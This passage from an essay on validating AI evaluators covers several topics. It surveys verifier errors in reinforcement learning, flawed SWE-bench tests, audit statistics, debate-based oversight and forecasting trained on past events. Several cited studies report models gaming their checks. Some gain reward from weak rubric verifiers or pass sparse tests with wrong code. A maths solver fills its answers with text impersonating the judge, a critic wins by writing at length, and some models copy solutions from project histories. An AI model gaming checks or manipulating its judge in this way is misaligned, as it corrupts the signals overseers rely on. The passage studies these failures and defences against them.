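Something similar has happened in mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the rewards from several verifiers with the judgement of a larger model, GPT-4o, on 1,000 training questions at each stage. The rewards from one small verifier, which its developers had fine-tuned for the job, diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgement after about 450 training iterations, while those from a rule-based verifier stayed close to it. GPT-4o's judgement isn't ground truth either, but the model hadn't trained against it.

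*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and makes a similar distinction between two uses. When someone uses a verifier to choose among recorded demonstrations or to rank finished control systems, nobody produced the candidates with its score in mind, and its errors average out over the collection. But when the score is the training reward, training pushes the robot's controller toward whatever scores well, so even a rare kind of wrongly scored behaviour can make the verifier useless.

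Wan and colleagues propose measuring the damage by scoring the first and last versions of a controller twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel of verifiers it never trained against. If the score rises by 0.30 with the training verifier and by 0.06 with the panel, the gain measured by the panel is only a fifth as large. The survey's evidence that this gap grows during training comes from language models, and nobody had yet made the corresponding measurement for robots.

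### Why cheap verifiers can still train good models

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* seems to suggest the opposite. Its medical, legal and financial questions came with rubrics (lists of weighted criteria), and the cheap verifier checked which criteria each answer met. The models being trained were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and three frontier models, the golden verifiers, scored them afterwards.

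Averaged over the three fields, the 8-billion-parameter models trained with Gemma 4 26B, the best-value verifier, scored only 0.010 below the best result from any tested verifier. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models would have. It was identified as the best value after the results were in, so a developer choosing a verifier in advance might do a little worse.

A verifier's agreement with the frontier models only roughly predicted how well a model trained with it would score. On a mixture of hard and easier medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the frontier models on 84% of criteria and Grok 4.20 on 78%. Yet training with Grok as the verifier raised the score from 0.33 to 0.46, while training with GPT oss raised it only to 0.37.

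The study's title is more reassuring than its results, because some verifiers harmed the models trained with them. LFM2 24B agreed with the frontier models only about half the time, and the smallest model trained with it ended up giving answers of about one token (a word or part of a word). Qwen3 8B is more worrying because anyone who looked only at its agreement figures would probably have accepted it. It agreed on 77% of criteria for hard medical questions, but training with it halved the 8-billion-parameter model's score, from 0.16 to 0.08. The study found no explanation for the drop.

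The two papers are compatible because the survey is about what a long search can find, while the study's training runs were short. The study scored its models after at most 100 training steps and included no dedicated test for exploitable errors. During the legal and financial runs, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. The added length may be useful detail or padding that the verifiers happened to reward. A verifier whose errors do little damage in a short run could still be a bad choice for a long one.

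*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in medicine and science, when models were trained with weak verifiers, a stronger panel didn't confirm the gains in reward. Stronger verifiers substantially reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

### Learning only from failures

Many quick checks are one-sided. Failing one shows that an answer is wrong, but passing one doesn't show that it is right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, training used an average of 1.9 public tests per problem, while the full test suites had 12. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote wrong programs that passed the public tests 8.7% of the time. These made up 20.7% of the programs that passed.

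The figures are much worse for TACO, a harder set, where 12.1% of the wrong programs passed and 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. These figures imply that about 6% of all the programs were right, so the few wrong programs that passed still outnumbered the right ones. A pass from the same kind of check is weaker evidence that a program is right when the problem is harder.

Xu and colleagues propose a method that makes failed answers less likely but does not reward passing ones. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. If four pass, the method multiplies the penalty on each of the 12 failures by 4/16. If none pass, it skips the problem, because the failures give no hint of what to write instead. The penalty on a failed answer also shrinks once the model is less likely to give that answer than it was before training.

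Averaged over five sets of coding, logic and maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the new method solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% after ordinary RLVR and 46.9% before training. These are the same problems the models trained on, although the full tests and answer keys were not used in training. The transfer results are more convincing: after training on CodeContests with the new method, the model solved 29.5% of problems on three other coding sets, compared with 23.3% after ordinary RLVR and 23.7% with no training. Ordinary RLVR also increased the share of passing programs that were wrong, while the new method lowered it from 20.7% to 16.6%.

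For an evaluator, though, success on a single attempt is a more useful measure than success in one of 16, because people who rely on an evaluator usually need a single verdict. With one attempt per problem on CodeContests, ordinary RLVR raised the success rate from 25.0% to 37.2%, while the new method raised it only to 26.9%. The formula helps explain why ordinary RLVR still worked. The public tests never failed a correct program, so $b$ was zero and $J$ was about 0.91 at the start.

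The new method also needs a check that catches many failures. On olympiad maths, each model audited its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. The method then beat ordinary RLVR by only 0.9 points for the smaller model and trailed it by 0.5 points for the larger.

### Tests that don't match the task

A check can also give the same result every time without measuring what people wanted it to measure. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes SWE-bench as a set of coding tasks in which a model receives a code repository and a description of a real problem, and has to write a patch that fixes it. Automated tests then check the patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that passed human review.

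In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a second review, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole set even if every other task is sound.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many patches that worked. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for things the description didn't mention. In OpenAI's example, the task came from an update that fixed three problems, and the tests check all three although the description mentions only one.

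OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark instead, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models passed by copying the solutions from the projects' histories.

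Most of these flaws make tests reject good patches, which raises $b$ in the formula. But the errors are systematic rather than random. A good patch fails every time if it uses a different function name from the original, while one that matches the original passes. An evaluator trained on such results would learn to predict how closely a patch resembles the one the project's programmers wrote, which is only a proxy for whether it fixes the problem. Running the tests more times wouldn't reveal the difference. Engineers had to read the tasks to find it, which takes much more work than running the tests.

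Even if every test were repaired, the tests still wouldn't measure whether another programmer could read the patch in two years. Training a model on the qualities that are checked can also make the others worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training with the stronger verifiers made answers more complete, but judges working without the rubric rated them lower on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. A rubric that mostly rewards an answer for including things presumably gives a model little reason to leave out a doubtful claim.

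The circularity objection is weak when a property can be checked cheaply and quickly, provided developers keep looking for new errors in the check as training continues. It is still a serious objection to trusting the same evaluator on qualities the check omits, however much those qualities should count toward an overall grade.

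## When a check is possible but costly

To find out whether another programmer could modify a patch, the software company has to give it to one who has never seen the code, ask for a small change, and record 1 if the change works and 0 if it doesn't. Each trial takes hours, so nobody will run one for all of the company's 10,000 patches. The evaluator can score all of them quickly, but its scores probably favor whatever its training rewarded. If the company picks patches at random, a couple of hundred trials are enough to measure that bias and remove it from the average score.

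### How 200 audits correct 10,000 scores

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose the evaluator scores a programmer's patch by estimating the chance that it will work.

1. The company averages the evaluator's scores over all 10,000 patches and gets 0.72.
2. It runs the trial on 200 randomly chosen patches. For each one it subtracts the score from the result, which gives an average error of −0.09.
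3. It adds the two numbers and gets a corrected average of 0.63.

With $f(x)$ for the score of patch $x$, $y$ for the result of a trial, $N$ for the number of patches and $n$ for the number of audits, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{y-f}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}}.$$

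If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the first term under the root is 0.0008, and the second is tiny because $N$ is large. The standard error is therefore about 0.028, and the true average is probably between 0.57 and 0.69. The evaluator's figure of 0.72 is outside that range.

The biased scores are still useful. If the company ignored them and averaged only the 200 trial results, the standard error would be 0.034, and it would need about 290 trials to match the precision of the combined estimate. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to survey statistics, which has long combined a small, careful sample with easily collected information about the whole population. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to AI judges that rate search results. It corrects the biased judges' figures, whereas most earlier work tried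 to build better judges.

The method requires no assumptions about how the evaluator works. An evaluator that scored patches by the length of their comments would make large and erratic errors, but a random sample would still estimate the average error correctly. Bad scores do widen the interval. *PPI++* (2023) notes that it can be wider than the interval from the audits alone, and adds a weight between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of uninformative scores.

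As with any validation, the company has to keep the audited patches out of the evaluator's training data, or the correction will be too small. It also needs enough audits. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the method can do worse than using the audits alone when there are very few audits, and its software doesn't report corrected statistics for fewer than 15 audits.

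How many audits are enough depends on how small a bias the company wants to find. With the same risks of a false alarm and a missed effect as in the preschool trial, the number it needs to detect an average error of size $d$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_{y-f}^2}{d^2}.$$

Getting the error down to 0.09 takes about 155 audits, and getting it down to 0.03 takes about 1,400. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives more exact formulas for planning, and warns that people who count predictions as real labels will plan too small a sample.

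This corrects only the average score. Subtracting 0.09 from every score leaves the patches in the same order, so the company still can't tell which of two patches is easier to modify. If the company then trains a model to write patches that score well, it needs new audits.

### How the choice of cases brings the bias back

Suppose half of the patches change a small, self-contained file, where a trial takes an hour. The other half change the billing system, where a trial takes nine hours. The evaluator's average error is −0.02 on the first half and −0.16 on the second, which average to the −0.09 above.

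A manager with a limited budget might well audit only the one-hour patches. The corrected average is then 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, and the evaluator seems almost unbiased. More of these audits make the problem worse. With 2,000 of them, the standard error falls to about 0.009, and the company becomes quite confident that the average is between 0.68 and 0.72, when the true figure is 0.63. The manager has reintroduced the preference for what is easy to check into the procedure meant to correct it. Which patches the company audits therefore matters at least as much as how many.

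The company can audit one half more than the other, as long as it draws patches at random within each half and weights each half by its true share in the average. Auditing 100 patches from each half takes 1,000 hours in total and gives a standard error of 0.028. In the same time, the company could run 250 short trials and 83 long ones, which lowers the standard error to 0.025. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly divides human labels unevenly among response types to get a shorter confidence interval.

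Even a random sample can give a wrong estimate if some of the checks are never finished. If programmers give up on 40 of the 100 long trials and the company averages the other 60, the average error is about −0.07 and the corrected figure is 0.65. An audit report should therefore state how many checks were left unfinished, and why.

Some methods do not select texts at random. *Metric Match* (2026) uses several AI judges' scores to choose texts for people to label, with the aim of estimating how one judge's scores relate to human scores. This may reduce the number of labels needed, but the sample could easily miss a mistake that all the judges share.

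### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

In research, too, an expert can rate an idea by reading the proposal, but finding out whether it works can take months. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared these two kinds of assessment using 43 ideas about how to prompt language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated all 43 by reading the proposals.

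They then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from that researcher's preferred topics, without revealing whether a human or an AI had written it. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers. At the study's rates of pay, this comes to roughly $120,000 before computing costs, or almost $3,000 for each idea tested.

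| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. After the experiments, the human ideas had higher average scores, but with only 43 ideas, the difference could be due to chance.

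Si and colleagues found that the early reviewers often assumed the experiments would succeed. In effect they judged how good an idea would be if it worked, which is a form of substitution. Reviewers who had the results also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that didn't generalize. The early ratings came from people, so the study isn't direct evidence about AI evaluators, but an evaluator trained on such ratings would presumably overrate the same ideas.

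The study also illustrates the danger of auditing only one kind of case. The overall score fell by 0.63 points for human ideas and by 1.98 for AI ideas. Someone who had tested only the human ideas and applied the same correction to the AI ideas would have expected the AI ideas to average 4.75, but they actually averaged 3.41.

Subtracting the right amount from the early ratings wouldn't have made them accurate for individual ideas. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, so the early ratings hardly helped identify the good ideas within either group. Correlations from two dozen cases are imprecise, but neither of these suggests a strong relationship.

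Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish. Only one of them stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out, so dropouts probably didn't distort the sample much. The larger limitation is that the final scores are still opinions. Reviewers saw real results, but a review of a short paper doesn't establish how valuable an idea is to the field.

### Learning from expensive results

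A developer who wants an evaluator of research ideas can try to reduce the work of running experiments. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to implement ideas about training language models and run the experiments. They then trained the model that proposes the ideas, using the results as its reward. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model converged on a few simple ideas.

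In the training described in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), each batch of ideas occupied 256 graphics processors at once in one setting and 1,024 in another. An idea that the system failed to implement received a reward of zero, however good it might have been. This rule plausibly favors ideas that are easy to implement, which may be part of why the model settled on simple ones. If so, the training introduced a preference for easily checked ideas even though its signal came from real experimental results.

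Another option is to use experiments that others have already run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from published papers and trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of them to predict which idea had done better. The model could also look up older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs it was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without this training was right about half the time. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22.

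Wen and colleagues ran several tests of whether the system had merely learned what a winning idea looks like. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of the losing ideas made little difference, and the system showed only a slight preference for longer ideas. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas from the execution study, well below 77% but better than guessing. The drop may be partly because published papers are a biased sample of experiments, since researchers seldom publish a new method that lost to the old one.

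Newer models do better without special training, although the tasks differ. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict the results of 269 machine-learning experiments. Each model saw the existing program, its score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 82% of cases, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). Bansal and colleagues estimate that running only the idea Opus ranks highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

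Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large effects. For Opus, the fitted line gives a predicted change of 0.61 for each unit of actual change. Any forecaster who is unsure will tend to predict less extreme results than the ones that occur, so this doesn't show that Opus was too cautious. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know the actual change for each unit predicted. From the same figures, that is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, so Opus's predicted gains were, if anything, somewhat too large.

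Its accuracy at predicting experiments varied widely between tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. A developer who had audited it only on toxic comments would have trusted it far too much on dog breeds.

Records of past experiments help models make better predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on over 2,600 experiments that used more than 171,000 processor-hours. When models had access to earlier results from the same research setting, the correlation between their predicted and actual rankings rose by 0.27. With a fixed number of experiments to run, access to these results raised the best gain the models found by 15.8%. Results from other settings raised it by 11.6%.

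The pattern is similar in social science. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions matched people's answers 26% better than the base model's in completely new studies, and the improvement was 71% for new conditions within a study it had partly seen. So what a model learns from costly checks does carry over to new questions, and more so when they are close to the old ones.

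These predictors could distort what people check. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, notes that a researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment and save the budget for uncertain ones. This is sensible in the short term, but if nobody ever runs the experiments whose results are predicted with high confidence, nobody will find out which of those predictions are wrong. Setting aside a small part of the budget for randomly chosen experiments would prevent this.

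### Debate down to a single disputed step

One can also try to make each check take less work, rather than running fewer checks. In a critique, one AI system points out flaws in another's answer, so the judge knows where to look. Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. Debate combines the two, with AI systems arguing for opposite conclusions in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model.

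*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how little the judge of a debate has to read. Suppose the question is whether a thousand receipts add up to less than $80,000. They add up to $80,050, but Alice, one of the two AI debaters, claims they add up to $79,950.

1. Alice has to write down the running total after every receipt.
2. Bob, the other debater, adds up the receipts himself and compares his totals with hers. He can accept her answer or point to one line that doesn't follow from the line before.
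3. Bob points to line 417, where a receipt for $570 takes Alice's total from $33,210 to $33,680.
4. The judge looks at these three numbers and nothing else. The new total should be $33,780, so Alice loses.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her lines must be wrong, because correct receipts and correct steps give the correct total. A capable Bob can find a wrong one. If every line is right, Bob loses whichever one he points to. The honest debater can therefore always win, and the judge does one addition instead of a thousand.

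Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for yes-or-no questions that a computation of $s$ elementary steps can answer. The judge needs to read at most $\log_2(s)+3$ bits: $\log_2(s)$ to identify the step Bob means, one for Alice's claimed result, and two for the step's inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, this is 23 bits. The debaters still have to do the whole computation, but the judge's time is usually the main constraint on checking.

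### What experiments with critique and debate have found

Early results were mixed. In trials from 2022, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 found clearer benefits when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see, but the benefits shrank or disappeared when everyone had the same information. Some of the gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the passage to the judge.

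In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge all the information from the start. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two.

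The successful critics were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims instead of just repeating them. On programming problems, for example, a critic could offer an input on which the program fails. With the critiques, the judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the earlier formula for noisy rewards, this lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ about the same, so $J$ rises by about 0.07 to 0.10. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

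In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train one model both to solve maths problems and to criticize solutions. The judge was a weaker model that was not updated during training. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or the critic. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

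Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap caused by missing answers. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued. This is more useful than the higher peak when there is no answer key, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit criticisms to 150 words to prevent this. They think manipulation is probably the default outcome without such restrictions. They tested only maths, and expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect where no objective answer exists.

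People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 507 people answered questions about unfamiliar technologies. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single AI assigned to one side of the question did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall may be due to chance.

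An accuracy of 57.6% is an improvement, since the study arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. But the verdicts are still wrong more than 40% of the time, so a company that used them as ground truth would measure the evaluator's errors very inaccurately.

The best format also seems to depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but the stronger judges did about 3% to 4% worse.

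### Steps that still need judgement

Adding up receipts is an easy case because anyone can check any step. Critics of decomposition object that many questions don't reduce to such steps. Alice could argue that a patch is readable because its names are clear, its functions are short and its comments are accurate. The judge can check each claim quickly. But Bob may accept all three and still dispute that they make the patch readable, which leaves the judge with nearly the original question.

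The theory of debate takes this judgement as given. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgement as an oracle that answers any question, and looks for forms of debate that consult it as rarely as possible. Asking fewer questions can help even if the remaining ones are hard. Suppose an argument rests on ten judgements and a person gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the person gets all ten right only 35% of the time. If debate narrows the disagreement to one judgement, the person only has to get that one right.

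However, a debater chooses which step the judge checks. A dishonest Bob will look for a correct step that people tend to misjudge, so the result depends on the judge's accuracy on the steps a skilled opponent would pick, which could be far lower than the 90% average. Like the manager who audited only the one-hour patches, the judge sees cases that somebody selected for their own reasons.

Sometimes no debater can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. In its example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime and splits the claim into many smaller ones, each stating that the number has no divisor in a certain range. Bob can use a quick mathematical test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor, so he knows that one of the smaller claims is false but not which one. The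 paper proposes that Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of naming the false one. In theory, this solves the problem for some arguments, but it doesn't make a difficult human judgement any easier.

The criticism is therefore right about the steps that need judgement, but debate can still be useful for questions that contain them. The company can use the debate verdicts as scores for all 10,000 patches and still give 200 random patches to programmers who try to modify them. If judges systematically fall for a certain kind of argument about readability, the average difference between the scores and the results of these trials will include that bias. Because the trials supply the ground truth, debate only has to make the scores more accurate.

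This works because the company has thousands of similar patches and can afford a few hundred trials. The city council has one preschool programme and money for perhaps one trial, which can check the programme but can't show how biased the council's evaluator is. When outcomes can be checked at a cost, the circularity objection does little to undermine an average corrected with enough random audits, provided they include the expensive cases. The objection still mostly holds when the budget covers only a handful of checks, or when the people running them choose the cases that are easiest to check.

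## When the outcome shows only after a long delay

A lottery for preschool places would show the programme's effect on vocabulary within about a year, but no amount of money can show, before the vote on the programme, what the children will earn at forty. The main way to train an AI evaluator on such delayed outcomes is to use events that have already happened and keep the results hidden from the model.

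### Treating the past as an unseen future

A language model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Later events are still in the future for the model, so developers can ask it to predict one that has already happened and mark its answer immediately. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) clearly explain how to train on such questions in *Future-as-Label*. Suppose the question is whether a state parliament will approve extra money for preschools by 30 June, and the parliament voted after the model's cutoff.

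1. The developers pick a date for the forecast, say 1 June, and collect only articles published by then.
2. The model reads them and makes four separate forecasts. It puts the chance of approval at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.
3. A second model, the resolver, reads later articles and reports that the parliament approved the money. The resolver never sees the forecasts, and training doesn't change it.
4. A formula scores each forecast against the result.
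5. The training program makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

In some newer systems the model searches the web itself, and a filter removes pages from after the forecast date.

The usual formula is the Brier score, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The four forecasts score 0.04, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.49. Their average is 0.235, so training favors the first two. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25, which makes that number a useful standard for having no skill. (*Future-as-Label* trains with a related formula, the log score, and reports Brier scores as well.)

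If the event really has probability $q$, the average Brier score of a forecast $p$ is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so a model can't improve its average score by exaggerating. With $q = 0.7$, the honest forecast of 0.7 averages 0.21, and a forecast of 1 averages 0.30. The second term is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove.

Luck makes any single result a poor label. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a die. A forecast of 1/6 for a six is exactly right, but if a six comes up, that forecast scores 0.69, while an unjustified forecast of 100% scores 0, the best possible score. To test how much this matters, Levy took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and replaced each answer with the result of a coin flip, using the answer as the percentage chance of heads. In one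 run, a model trained on the flips did nearly as well as one trained on the true answers, but in another, it did little better than a model that had learned only the answer format.

Levy's main experiment therefore used prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, as the training target instead of actual outcomes. A price of 62 cents implies a 62% chance. Prices are less noisy than single results and are available immediately, even for events decades away. But a price reflects the bettors' opinion, so a model that learns to predict prices will presumably learn the bettors' mistakes too.

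### What training on past events has achieved

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. They found that dividing each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which works well for maths and code, made the forecasts more extreme. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%. A confident forecast usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and the division makes those gains and losses similar in size.

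In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own searches while training it on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The table gives Brier scores from these two studies and from *Future-as-Label*. The questions differ between rows, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Time from forecast to result | Test questions | Trained model | Best other AI model | Market price |
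|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Random point while the market was open | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Days to several weeks | 293 | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3 235B) | Not compared |
| Afifi and colleagues | 7 to 90 days | 265 | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

The 2026 result in the second row is the most encouraging. Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and training brought its score well below that of a model seven times its size. In the 2025 study, the trained model's lead over o1 was small but statistically significant, and the market was still far ahead of both.

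Afifi and colleagues report that their model beat every frontier model they tested, but its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is only 0.002. If the difference between the two models' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error over 265 questions is about 0.009, so the lead is well within noise. Both models scored slightly worse than predicting 50% every time. On the 104 questions where the market was least certain, the trained model scored 0.274 and Opus 0.281, and both trailed the constant 50% prediction by more. Training did improve calibration, reducing the average gap between the stated chances and how often the events happened from 0.185 to 0.128.

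Developers can also wait for real results. In Han, Zhang and colleagues' *FutureWorld* (2026), a model makes forecasts every evening about 500 events due the next day, and the system scores them 24 hours later. Three small models improved over eight days of this training. On average, 35.65% of the questions had no answer available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. Events that finish on time may be easier to predict than postponed ones, so even with a one-day delay, the training favors what is easier to check.

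Where these studies state how far ahead they forecast, the longest delay is 90 days.

### How knowledge of the future leaks in

Tests on past events are misleading if the model can find out or remember what happened. Even the wording of a question can reveal the answer. Suppose a set of settled questions collected in June 2025 includes "Will the minister resign before 2027?" The minister must have resigned, because a "no" couldn't be settled until 2027. In their 2025 study, Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed when they assembled the set.

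Searches can also give a forecasting model information from after the forecast date. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, point out that publishers update old articles and that search engines rank pages using later information, so they used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and gave the model nothing from the month before each question was settled. They also had AI models write roughly 52,000 training questions from news articles, and found that the questions often contained hints about the answer. Training with those hints left in made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints instead of weighing evidence.

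The hardest leak to prevent is through what the model already learned in training. *Future-as-Label* trained a Qwen3 model on forecasts dated from July 2024 onward and says that all the events came after the model's cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no published cutoff and that the models give inconsistent dates when asked. Qwen3's developers released it in April 2025, so its original training text may have included some of the events used for training in the paper, and perhaps a few of those used for testing.

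Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, measured memory directly by giving models a date and asking about economic growth at that time. Models trained only on earlier text, which couldn't know the answer, still ranked a period of strong growth above a weak one up to 64% of the time, because growth tends to be stronger in some eras than in others. Anyone who assumed that a model without memory would score 50% would wrongly conclude that these models remembered the answers. Most modern models did remember which years had strong growth, but the paper found no detectable advantage from this in realistic forecasts of the US economy.

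Training on later data can even make forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) compared versions of models that forecast numerical series and found that versions trained past the forecast date typically did worse than the version trained only up to that date. Developers therefore can't work out how much to subtract from a score just from knowing there was a leak. They have to compare the model with one that wasn't trained on data about the events.

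### Why there are so few separate decades

Developers can find thousands of new questions about events a few weeks ahead. To test ten-year forecasts against known outcomes, they need a model whose knowledge ends at least ten years ago, and there are few separate ten-year periods to test on.

An archive covering 1995 to 2025 holds three ten-year windows that don't overlap. Starting a new window every month would give 241, but each would share all but one month with the next.

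Asking more questions about the same decade helps less than one might expect. The financial crisis of 2008 affected jobs, house prices and elections in many countries, so a forecaster who didn't foresee it would have been wrong about many things at once. If the scores on any two of $n$ questions have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

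independent questions. With a thousand questions and a correlation of 0.05, this is $1000/50.95$, or about 20. A million questions would still be worth about 20, because the formula can never exceed $1/\rho$. The whole 30-year archive is therefore worth about 60 independent questions.

With the same correlation, 500 questions about tomorrow are worth only about 19 independent ones. But there is a new set every day, and if different days were independent, a year of these sets would be worth about 7,000 independent questions.

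Sixty questions are enough to detect an evaluator that is badly wrong, but not much more. If its Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is about 0.03. An evaluator whose true average is 0.20 could easily look no better than one that always answers 50%, which scores 0.25. The archive can't help with earnings at forty because it contains no 36-year window.

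### Models trained only on old text

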